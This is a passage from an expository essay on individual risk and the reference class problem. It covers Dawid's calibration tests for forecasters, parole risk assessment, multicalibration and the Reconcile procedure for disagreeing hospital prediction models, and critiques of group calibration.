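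Devanesan recommends using group data to build a model of what causes the outcome, inferring the patient's propensity from that model, and setting the credence equal to it. Causal knowledge could help with the two drugs, for example if a pharmacologist knew that one stopped the body from absorbing the other. But someone would still have to choose the model's variables and form, and the patient's single outcome could not show whether the model's estimate of her propensity was correct.

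## A weather forecaster: testing individual probabilities against group frequencies

In every case so far, someone has started with a group's rate and tried to work out one person's probability from it. After finding no fully satisfactory way to do this, Dawid instead takes the individual probabilities as given and asks what they imply about group frequencies. He calls this approach "individual to group", or i2G.

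Dawid's main example is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain for the next day on television every evening. She may choose any number. The days don't have to be alike in all relevant characteristics, and she doesn't have to judge them exchangeable. The events could even be of different kinds, such as rain on Monday and an election result on Tuesday. But if viewers are to trust her, her probabilities should bear some relation to what happens.

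Dawid compares the forecasts with the actual weather, not with a "true probability" of rain, so he doesn't have to assume that one exists. In 1968 Roberts tried to define the true probability as the long-run frequency of rain on days that were identical in all relevant respects. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid doubted that anyone could identify such days in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on them.

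### Four tests

Forecasts are *calibrated* over a set of days if their average matches the proportion of those days on which it rains. Dawid describes four tests of calibration, which differ in how a tester may choose the days. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain.

The *overall test* compares the average forecast over all days with the fraction of days on which it rains. It rains on half the days, so the forecaster who always says 50% passes. Someone who says 20% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one also passes, since those forecasts average 50% too.

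The *stated-probability test* uses only the days with a particular forecast. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The forecaster who gets the weather backwards now fails, because it rains on all of the days with a 20% forecast, but the forecaster who always says 50% still passes.

The *fixed-subset test* uses a set of days, such as every second day, that the tester chooses without looking at the weather or the forecaster's information. The forecaster who always says 50% fails this test, because on odd-numbered days her forecasts average 50% but it rains every time.

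If the pattern were less regular, testing her 50% forecasts on subsets of days chosen in advance would not reveal the problem. Suppose that 80% of days have the same weather as the day before, with no further pattern. In the long run it rains on about half the days in any such subset, so 50% looks right. But anyone who knew today's weather could make a better forecast for tomorrow, giving an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one.

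The *information-based test* therefore lets the tester choose which days to include, using whatever the forecaster knew the evening before each one. The tester could choose the days that follow a wet day. It rains on 80% of them, so a forecaster who says 50% fails. Dawid's own example is the Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

| Weather | Forecasts | Overall | Stated probability | Fixed subset | Information-based |
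|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 20% before wet days, 80% before dry days | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Alternating | Always 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| In spells | Always 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| In spells | 80% after wet days, 20% after dry days | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The tester may choose days using only what the forecaster knew. Otherwise he could choose only days that turned out dry, and anyone who had ever forecast a chance of rain would fail. Dawid also can't allow every possible list of days, because one of those lists contains exactly the dry days. He therefore considers only lists that a computer program could pick out.

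Dawid calls forecasts *valid* if they use only a specified body of information, the *information base*, and pass the information-based test for every such set. Suppose an assessor knows only each offender's category on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Her forecasts are valid if she gives everyone in a category that category's reoffending rate. For her, individualized risk and individual risk are the same.

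### Certain of passing

The forecaster can't dismiss these tests as an outside standard. Dawid proved in 1982 that a *coherent* forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain that she will pass them. For any permitted infinite set of days, she must give probability 1 to the claim that the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes neither independence nor exchangeability.

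To see why, suppose her forecast for a test day is p. Her error is 1 − p if it rains and −p if it doesn't, so by her own probabilities the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0,

whatever has happened before. Her total error therefore behaves, in her own view, like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets. Each error has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of her average error after n test days is at most 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000.

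This shows that the average error is probably small after many days, but not that it stays small. To prove that it does, Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n. The variances of these terms add up to at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24. Because this total is finite, the sum of the terms converges with probability 1, so the average error goes to zero.

If she fails a test, an event to which she gave probability 0 has happened. In his 2004 paper, Dawid treats this as grounds for rejecting her whole system of probabilities, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must risk refutation. If she passes, her probabilities have survived so far, but they have not been proved true.

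Dawid also found the theorem troubling. Suppose that each evening a forecaster in Denver names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 80 times. Most people would conclude that she guesses too low. But by her own probabilities the days were like tosses of a fair coin, so she has to attribute the result to luck, even though the probability of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. She can't coherently correct her next forecast for this record, because that forecast should already account for it.

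### Seidenfeld's objection

In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure that she will be well calibrated. A forecaster who treats rain as a coin toss, and always says 50%, is certain that she will pass every test. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's 1982 paper, described a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. That person is equally certain of passing every test.

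Dawid can answer that a forecaster who is certain of passing may still fail. If the weather really alternates, the person Kadane described will pass and the forecaster who always says 50% will fail. Yonggang Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, makes the same point formally. Coherence guarantees calibration under the probability law that the forecaster uses, but the weather may follow another law. So Seidenfeld is right that the forecasters' expectations don't favor either of them, but a record of the actual weather can favor one over the other.

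This answer leaves a forecaster who was certain of passing the test with no coherent way to respond when she fails. Dawid thinks she should treat her probabilities as a hospital would treat a computer program for diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and changing or replacing them when they clearly don't. He admits that this is "intrinsically incoherent" and that someone who does it isn't guaranteed to be better calibrated than someone who stays coherent.

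Kadane pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about a long-run limit, so a forecaster who had done terribly for a decade could still say that her errors will eventually even out. Dawid suggests choosing a test in advance and doubting her probabilities if the result is one she considered nearly impossible. This resembles an ordinary significance test, and he found no clear logical principles for settling the details.

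*The calibration question* proposes that a forecaster may attribute a bad run to luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that her knowledge is inadequate. If the temperature in Denver exceeded her figure on 6 days out of 10, luck would be a good explanation, since a fair coin tossed 10 times lands heads at least 6 times more than a third of the time. Luck would be a very poor explanation if the temperature exceeded her figure on 80 days out of 100.

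### Why valid forecasts converge

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid showed that if two sets of forecasts use the same information and both pass every test, the difference between them must shrink to zero in the long run.

Suppose Ada and Ben both issue valid forecasts, which they calculate by computer from the same weather records. If Ada's forecast were at least 10 points higher than Ben's on infinitely many days, a tester could pick out those days, because both forecasts come from information available the evening before. Ada's average on those days would be at least 10 points above Ben's, which is impossible because both averages have to match the same frequency of rain. So from some day onward, Ada's forecast is never 10 or more points above Ben's. The same argument works for a gap of one point or a tenth of a point.

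This comes close to fixing a probability for each day. Ada's forecasts can change every day, and she does not have to choose a reference class or find other days just like tomorrow. Yet anyone else who uses her information and passes every test must eventually announce almost the same figures. Dawid finds this remarkable because the tests involve only frequencies in groups of days.

### What the tests leave open

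The result does not determine the probability for any particular day. If Ada changed her first thousand forecasts to 99%, every long-run average would stay the same and her forecasts would still be valid. Similarly, an assessor could change her figure for one prisoner to any value without affecting the validity of her forecasts as a whole.

Some changes to infinitely many forecasts are also undetectable. Suppose one model gives every toss of a coin a 50% probability of heads. Another treats the tosses as independent and adds 40 percentage points divided by the number of the toss, which gives 90% for the first toss, 70% for the second and 54% for the tenth. The added amounts shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. Dawid explains that in such cases the two models agree about which events have probability 0 or 1, so no test of the kind he proposes can reject one and not the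 other. He thinks this matters little for prediction, because the models' forecasts become practically identical. But it matters a great deal to someone betting on the first toss, where the forecasts are 50% and 90%.

The tests also don't provide a method for producing valid forecasts. In 1982 Dawid doubted that any coherent system could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved it impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast, so that the frequency of rain never matches the stated probability. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast.

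Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) gives a simpler version of the argument, which he credits to both Oakes and Dawid. An adversary who controls the weather makes it snow whenever the forecast probability of snow is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. If the forecasts continue forever, the snowy days or the dry days form an infinite set, and the forecasts in that set don't match how often it snows.

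A forecaster can do better by choosing her probabilities partly at random. According to *Asymptotic Calibration*, an adversary who controls the weather can always defeat a forecaster who doesn't randomize. But if she randomizes, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing which probability she has drawn, she can pass the stated-probability test whatever the weather. She needs no knowledge of meteorology to do this, which again shows how weak the test is.

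Real weather does not respond to television forecasts, and Dawid argued that the adversary's sequences are rare because every coherent forecaster who works by computer gives them a total probability of 0. Belot replies that they are typical by another standard mathematical measure. He imagines two players who take turns extending the weather record, each adding as many days as they like. One player, who wants the forecaster to fail, can copy the adversary on each turn until the average error on high-forecast or low-forecast days is at least 25 points. Whatever the other player does, such errors keep recurring, so the forecaster is never calibrated.

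Which of these measures matters depends on how the outcomes arise. Studies that Dawid cites found experienced weather forecasters well calibrated on the whole, which is some evidence that weather is not so unfavourable to forecasters. Belot himself sees no special problem for a practical statistician. But people, unlike weather, can respond to predictions. If a parole service supervises prisoners more closely because they are forecast to be high-risk, and this prevents some violence, the forecast risks will turn out too high.

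The order of the cases can matter too. Days come in a natural order, but the results in Karl's examinations form a grid of students, papers and resits. An assessor who goes through Karl's papers in turn, knowing nothing that distinguishes them, has to forecast a 20% chance that he fails each one, including Statistics. If she instead goes through the Statistics candidates in turn, knowing nothing that distinguishes them, she has to forecast a 50% chance of failure for each, including Karl. In 2004 Dawid called the exact order "asymptotically unimportant", but in *On Individual Risk* he lists dependence on the order as a potentially serious limitation, because different sequences might impose inconsistent requirements.

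### When 40% becomes 20% or 60%

Which forecasts are valid also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose Ada knows only whether it rained on previous days, while Carla also has a barometer. Each issues forecasts that are valid given her information. Ada forecasts a 40% chance of rain on 1,000 days, and it rains on 400 of them. Carla's barometer shows falling pressure before 500 of those days and steady pressure before the other 500.

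| Barometer | Days | Ada's forecast | Carla's forecast | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 500 | 40% | 60% | 300 |
| Steady | 500 | 40% | 20% | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 40% on average | 400 |

It rains on 40% of the days when Ada says 40%. Carla knows everything that Ada knows, so a tester can check her forecasts on those days too, and they have to average 40%. If the pressure had been falling before only a quarter of those days, and Carla still said 60% for that quarter, her forecasts for the rest would have to average about 33%.

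The convergence result does not apply to Ada and Carla, because Carla's forecasts use information that Ada lacks. Ada's 40% forecasts fail the test if the tester can look at the barometer, since it rains on 60% of the days with falling pressure. If the pressure is falling this evening, 40% is valid relative to the rain record, and 60% is valid relative to the rain record plus the barometer. Dawid concludes that individual risk is always relative to the available information. Someone who can see the barometer should use 60%. If nobody can, he sees no benefit in speculating about the hidden 20% and 60%, particularly since another instrument would split the days differently.

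Now suppose the state of the atmosphere completely determines the next day's weather. A forecaster who knew everything relevant would say 100% on 400 of the 1,000 days and 0% on the other 600. These figures would be the days' deep risks. Ada's 40% would still be valid given what she knows, so people who believe the world is deterministic can use probabilities between 0% and 100% without contradicting themselves.

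Such probabilities would also be useful. Höltgen argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events in a set will happen, though not which ones. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) uses an example to show how this helps with decisions. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and going without one on a wet day causes 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%.

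If you followed Ada's forecasts, you would carry an umbrella on all 1,000 days and lose 600 units for the dry ones. With Carla's forecasts, you would carry it only when the pressure was falling and lose 500 units, made up of 200 for the dry days in that group and 300 for the 100 wet days when you left it at home. Perfect forecasts would reduce the loss to zero. Ada's would still be better than never carrying an umbrella, which would lose you 1,200 units.

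### Cain's parole hearing

Dawid's own position, which he calls tentative, is close to the Personalist's. He imagines assessing the risk that Cain, a prisoner seeking parole, will commit a violent act within 24 months of release. He would consider everything he knew about Cain and about other people, like and unlike him, and settle on the odds at which he would be willing to bet. The rate of violence among people like Cain would inform those odds but not determine them, unless a condition such as exchangeability held.

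A parole board may reasonably ask why it should care about Dawid's personal odds. He answers that it should compare his earlier forecasts with what happened, using versions of the calibration tests designed for limited data. If the forecasts matched the outcomes badly, the board is entitled to ignore his figure for Cain. If they have passed a good range of tests, it can have "some limited confidence" in that figure, since other assessors with the same information and equally good records should tend to agree with him.

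The board can check the forecaster's probabilities without knowing how he reached them. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, consider criteria that judge a forecaster only by the forecasts issued, so a company's probabilities could be checked even if it kept its formula secret. Dawid adds that nobody should judge the forecaster by how close he comes to the objective individual risks, because nobody could know them and, in Dawid's words, "there are no such things!"

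As Dawid says, the inference from an assessor's good record to Cain's own probability is informal. The convergence result concerns infinite sequences, and even then it does not determine any single forecast. A parole record also covers only prisoners the board released. A good record is a reason to trust the assessor's forecasts in general, but the board can extend that trust to the forecast for Cain only if his case is not unusual for that assessor.

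Dawid would ideally use the most detailed information available, but more detail makes valid forecasts harder to produce. As in Sam's case, few people share a long list of characteristics, so there are few outcomes to check a forecast against, and the forecast depends largely on the assessor's judgment. Dawid therefore suggests that an assessor might use only a few characteristics, which a statute could specify. He describes this as trading *incisiveness* (the possibility of sharper forecasts based on everything known) for *robustness* (a better chance that the forecasts are valid).

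Suppose that 1,000 prisoners match Cain on the permitted characteristics, and that 40% of them would be violent if released. A detailed assessment could separate them into 500 with a 20% rate and 500 with a 60% rate. If the board uses the restricted forecast and releases only people whose risk is below 30%, it keeps all 1,000 in prison, including the 500 in the lower-risk group, 400 of whom would not have been violent. If it releases everyone below 50%, it frees all 1,000, including the 500 in the higher-risk group, 300 of whom would be violent. Leaving information out can therefore harm either prisoners or their victims.

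These losses occur only if someone can tell the two groups apart. If an assessor uses interviews that reveal nothing relevant to sort the prisoners into "20%" and "60%" groups, 40% of each group will commit violence. A board that releases the 500 with the lower figure will then see 200 of them commit violence, twice as many as it expected. Dawid thinks the loss of incisiveness may well be worth accepting in courts and many other settings, because experts are often far more confident in their detailed judgments than their records justify.

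Seidenfeld warned that scoring forecasters on calibration over a short run tempts them to ignore relevant evidence and quote the more predictable rate of a larger group. An assessor who said 40% for everyone would be safe from a poor calibration score, even if she privately believed that Cain's risk was 20%. Dawid's proposal would at least make the restriction on evidence public, so the board would know what the 40% left out.

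The board may also know things that the forecast omits. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) points out that treating a calibrated probability as the true one is the best policy only for a decision-maker who has no other information. Board members who have read Cain's file and spoken to him have more information. Dawid allows that a prisoner might appeal because the permitted characteristics omitted something relevant to his case, but he would require the prisoner to show that the omission mattered.

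## Two hospital models that disagree: what many predictions can settle

Cain's parole board wanted one probability, but a hospital may use the same model for thousands of patients. Roth and Tolbert argue that having many patients helps with one of two problems. The *individual reference class problem* concerns one person's probability, and they think data can't solve it. The *reference class problem at scale* arises when two models fit the data equally well but often give people substantially different probabilities. They think data can make this second problem very small.

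Their example is a hospital that predicts whether each patient will return within 12 weeks of discharge, to decide who should get home visits from a nurse. If two equally good models would send the nurses to different patients, the hospital seems to have no justification for choosing one over the other.

### Fitting every group the hospital checks

As with the weather forecasts, the hospital can compare average predictions with rates. Roth and Tolbert call a model *consistent* with a reference class S, to within a tolerance ε, if

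|average prediction for the people in S − rate of the outcome in S| ≤ ε.

A model is *multicalibrated* if it is consistent with every class in a chosen collection. The classes may overlap, and some may depend on the model's own predictions, such as "women to whom the model gives 20%". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced the idea and proved that such a model exists for any collection of large classes. If the collection includes both Englishmen and consumptives, the model's average prediction has to be right for each class, so no one has to choose between them.

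But two models can pass the same checks and still disagree. Suppose a hospital has new records for 10,000 patients, 4,000 of whom have diabetes. Models A and B give identical predictions for the 6,000 without diabetes, and those predictions are right on average in every class the hospital checks. The table covers the other 4,000.

| Patients with diabetes | Number | Model A | Model B | Returned |
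|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 350 |
| Women 65 and over | 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 350 |
| Men 65 and over | 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 250 |
| Women under 65 | 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 250 |

The hospital checks men, women, people under 65, people 65 and over, and people with and without diabetes. Among diabetic men, both models give an average risk of 30%, and 30% of these men returned. The same is true of diabetic women and of each age group. Both models therefore pass every check, although their predictions differ by 20 percentage points for every patient with diabetes.

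The hospital would have found the problem if it had checked men under 65 separately. But as Sam's case showed, twenty yes-or-no attributes already define more than a million groups. The hospital can't check them all, so it needs a way to choose which ones to check.

### Using the disagreement to choose the class

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement itself to find the class. Their procedure, Reconcile, needs records that nobody used to train either model. It works as follows:

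1. List the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Divide the list into patients for whom model A's prediction is higher and patients for whom model B's is higher.
3. In each part, compare each model's average prediction with the rate at which the patients returned.
4. Find the largest error, taking into account both the size of the gap and the number of patients. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in that part by the amount of the gap.
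5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of patients.

The division in step 2 is essential. Both models average 30% over all 4,000 patients with diabetes, which is exactly right, so checking the undivided list would reveal no error.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points. Model B's prediction is higher than model A's for 2,000 patients, the younger men and older women. Model A predicts 0.2 for them and model B predicts 0.4. Of these patients, 700 returned, a rate of 0.35. Model A is off by 0.15 and model B by 0.05, so the hospital raises model A's prediction for these patients to 0.35. At least one model had to be off by 0.1 or more, whatever the rate, because the two predictions are 0.2 apart.

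To measure the improvement, Roth and colleagues use the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. Model A's average squared error on these patients was

(700 × 0.8² + 1,300 × 0.2²) / 2,000 = 0.25,

and after the correction it is

(700 × 0.65² + 1,300 × 0.35²) / 2,000 = 0.2275.

The error has fallen by 0.0225, which is 0.15². The reduction always equals the square of the gap. Averaged over all 10,000 patients, the reduction is a fifth as large, or 0.0045.

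The correction makes the predictions worse for the 1,300 patients who did not return, because it raises their predicted risk of returning from 0.2 to 0.35.

In the next round, the hospital checks the predictions for the older men and younger women. Model A gives them 40% and model B gives them 20%, and 500 of the 2,000 returned, a rate of 25%. Model A is again off by 15 points, so the hospital lowers model A's prediction to 25%. The models now differ by only 5 points for each patient with diabetes, and the procedure stops. Model B still gives 40% to a group with a rate of 35%, because a 5-point difference is too small to trigger another correction.

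### Why the procedure must stop

Let ε be the tolerance, and let α be the share of patients for whom the hospital will accept a larger difference. As long as the models differ by more than ε for at least α of the patients, one of the two parts contains at least α/2 of all patients. In that part, at least one model's average is off by at least ε/2. The best available correction therefore lowers a model's average squared error by at least

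(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The full procedure rounds its corrections, which can use up half of this gain. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the number of rounds T is limited:

T ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' squared errors at the start. When the procedure stops, the models differ by more than ε for fewer than α of the patients, and neither has a higher squared error than before.

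So if two models are equally accurate but disagree widely, the hospital can improve at least one of them. This is consistent with the disagreement among the ovarian tumour models, because each method of building a model allows only certain kinds of formula, and the best formulas of one kind can disagree. Reconcile may produce a model of a different kind from either one it started with.

Roth and Tolbert give an example where both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1. They say it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records to be 95% confident that the predictions will agree within 0.05 for 95% of patients. These figures leave out constant factors that aren't 1 in the theory. The 800 is 0.1/0.05³, whereas the explicit limit above gives 16 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.05²) = 25,600 rounds.

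The number of records needed is even less certain. An explicit formula in the 2022 paper, which allows for starting models of any accuracy, requires about a billion records at these settings. Even then, it guarantees only that the models differ for no more than 10% of patients. Such formulas cover the worst case, so a hospital might need far fewer records, but 34,000 are not guaranteed to be enough.

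The number of attributes doesn't affect these limits. Roth and colleagues say their results would be the same if each record included the position of every molecule in the patient's body. An analyst would find nobody who matched Sam on so many details, but Reconcile only has to estimate rates in large groups defined by the models' predictions.

### Tests on real data

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested the Reconcile procedure on five datasets, including records of income, credit and reoffending. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. In 4,517 runs, Reconcile stopped after one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. On separate data, disagreements larger than 0.2 had almost always disappeared.

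A tolerance of 0.2 is loose for medicine. Predictions of 9% and 28% would count as agreement, although a doctor who treats an ovarian tumour as suspicious above 10% would act only on the second. The few rounds in these tests don't show how quickly models would agree to within 0.05.

In another experiment, Behzad and colleagues replaced one model's predictions for a racial minority with random numbers, then reconciled it with a model that had learned about that group. Afterward, the damaged model predicted the minority's outcomes almost as well as the other one, a benefit that averaging the two models might not provide.

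With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which the analyst reconciles them, so the same person can get different predictions. On the income data, one order produced a final squared error of 0.155 and another produced 0.146.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) developed a version of reconciliation that starts with the pair of models that disagree most. It often reduced disagreement across a whole set of models to almost nothing. They warn that reconciliation alone can't fix an error all the models share, because the models don't disagree there. To find such errors, they also compare each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar people.

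Another recommended step, *outlier correction*, is harder to justify when the aim is to estimate risks. If nearly all the models give someone a low probability but the outcome occurs anyway, the full version changes that outcome in the training data and retrains the models. But an unlikely outcome isn't necessarily a mistake in the record. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% risk, every model correctly gives them 5%, and 50 of them return. If 5% is low enough to make those 50 count as outliers, the corrected data will show that nobody returned, and the retrained models will estimate a risk close to zero.

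*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proposes training models so that they approximately agree from the start, which would spare the hospital a separate reconciling step. But models can share a wrong figure, whether they agreed from the start or were reconciled later.

### Kasey, who is still in dispute

Roth and colleagues consider a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models still differ by more than one percentage point. He may well ask why he should care that the models agree about the other 99%.

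They admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They can only promise that few people are in his position, which makes it practical for an institution to treat those people differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favorable to them. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, that would mean about 100 cases. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but it gives Kasey extra attention without finding his risk.

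The other 99% have no guarantee about their individual risks either. As with a single weather forecast, someone could change one patient's prediction and the models would still pass every test. Raising it from 20% to 90% in both models would raise the average in a class of 2,000 people by 0.035 percentage points, far too little to detect. Roth and Tolbert accept this and say their procedure cannot eliminate the individual problem.

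Models can also agree on the right rate for a group while missing large differences within it, as Ada did without a barometer. Suppose the hospital obtains model C, which includes whether patients live alone. Among the patients to whom model A now gives 35%, model C correctly predicts a rate of 50% for those living alone. If the hospital reconciles the two models, the predicted risk for one of these patients will rise from 35% to 50%, although nothing about him has changed.

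Roth and colleagues regard this openness to challenge as a strength. They show that a hospital can judge a very large number of challenges to a model using one set of records reserved for testing. Each successful challenge reduces the model's squared error, so only a limited number can lead to large corrections. But a challenger has to identify a large group for which the model's average prediction is wrong, so a patient can't bring a challenge by showing only that the model is wrong about her.

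### Has agreement solved the reference class problem?

Tolbert had made a stronger claim in an earlier paper with Chang and Diana. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) treats the reference class problem as equivalent to the problem of equally accurate models that disagree, and offers Reconcile as a solution to both. It relies on Dawid's theorem that valid forecasts based on the same information must converge, and describes this agreement as solving the reference class problem.

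That theorem concerns forecasts that pass every permitted test over an infinite sequence, and even then it does not determine any single forecast. A hospital has finite records and can check only some classes. Chang and colleagues note that multicalibrated models are not unique when data are limited, and that the reconciled model approximates individual probabilities only as far as the data allow. Roth and Tolbert's later position, that scale reduces one problem but not the other, fits the mathematics better.

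Chang and colleagues' opening example shows why the difference matters. Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian toll collector living in New Jersey, arrived at Kennedy Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court believed he might have made eight such trips and needed to estimate how much heroin he had smuggled in total. A government statistician used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but could have used data on smugglers caught anywhere, or on those living in New Jersey.

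With enough data, Reconcile could help the court choose between two models of how much smugglers carry, by checking the models' averages for large groups. But Shonubi's sentence depended on what he had carried on particular trips, and a model that was right about those groups could still be wrong about him.

### Patients from one fixed distribution

The theorem also assumes that the hospital's records are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, and it guarantees agreement only for patients from that distribution. A Personalist who doesn't know the distribution would judge such patients exchangeable, as she would tosses of an unfamiliar coin. So the theorem still depends on exchangeability, which seemed unrealistic for Sam.

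Exchangeability is a weaker assumption for the hospital than for Sam's neighbor. To use the mortality file's rate, she would have had to treat Sam as exchangeable with people who matched him on a few attributes, even though she had noticed his weight loss. The hospital has to treat the next patient as exchangeable with earlier patients only before it looks at the patient's record, and it can then use everything in the record to make a prediction. But a doctor who notices something the record omits is in the same position as Sam's neighbor.

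The premise can also fail for the whole hospital. If its records come from Rome and its next patients are in Malmö, two models could agree closely and both be wrong about the new patients. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that if the sample misrepresents the population, the models may still disagree about many people of types that are rare in the sample.

Acting on the predictions can change the rates, as closer supervision of high-risk prisoners might. If nurse visits prevent a fifth of the returns to hospital in the group with a 35% rate, the rate falls to 28%, and a model that matched the old records exactly now predicts a rate 7 points too high for that group.

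### What Emily's score of 8 means

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges a common argument for checking whether a risk score is calibrated within groups. The argument is that if Black and white people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, the score "means the same thing" for both, so a judge can interpret it without considering race. Hu objects that each person belongs to many other groups.

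In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. The table shows how often people with a score of 8 have the outcome in some of the groups Emily belongs to.

| People with a score of 8 | Rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Calibration by race suggests that Emily's 8 means 80%, but the rates for women and for white 20-year-old women are lower. To choose among these figures, a judge must solve the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. Hu adds that if the judge already had a way to find the right class for each person, she could look up that class's rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

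In Hu's view, checking more groups only brings the algorithm closer to a solution, because only perfect prediction can be calibrated in every group. If an algorithm makes any errors, someone can define a group of just the people it was wrong about, and it will not be calibrated in that group.

The best reply is that this standard is too strict. Nobody can tell who belongs to the group of mistakes until the outcomes are known, so if the predictions fail in that group, that is no reason to change them. For the same reason, Dawid doesn't let a tester select only the days that turned out dry.

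In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) developed a more general version of multicalibration that makes this restriction precise. They imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or artificial ones that a computer drew at random using the program's probabilities. If the program gives a patient a 70% chance of survival, the computer marks her as a survivor with probability 0.7. The program passes if the board can't tell the two kinds of file apart.

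Formally, a test A takes a patient and an outcome and produces 1 or 0. The program satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a chosen family of tests if, for every test in the family,

|P(A = 1 with real outcomes) − P(A = 1 with artificial outcomes)| ≤ ε.

The board may have one of four levels of access. At the first it sees only the files and outcomes, and at the second it also sees the predictions. At the third it can query the program about other patients, and at the fourth it can read the program's code. Dwork and colleagues show that passing at the second level is essentially the same as being multicalibrated for a related collection of groups. They also show that the third and fourth levels are harder to pass, and take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the risk programs that courts use, instead of giving them only past predictions.

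Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no practical test of their files can tell which are which. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival passes, but it will fail if someone later invents a test that separates the two groups. So whether a probability passes depends on which tests are available, much as whether a forecast is valid in Dawid's sense depends on the information base.

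This answers Hu's point about perfect prediction, but not the example of Emily. Emily's sex is known in advance, so the lower rate among women is a legitimate reason to doubt that her score means 80%. An algorithm multicalibrated for all combinations of race, age and sex would have to separate the groups that now share a score of 8, and would give white 20-year-old women like Emily figures that average 70%. Hu accepts that such corrections may make individual predictions more accurate. But the 70% would still be the rate for people who share Emily's recorded characteristics. If the algorithm also recorded that she had a disability, her figure might change again.
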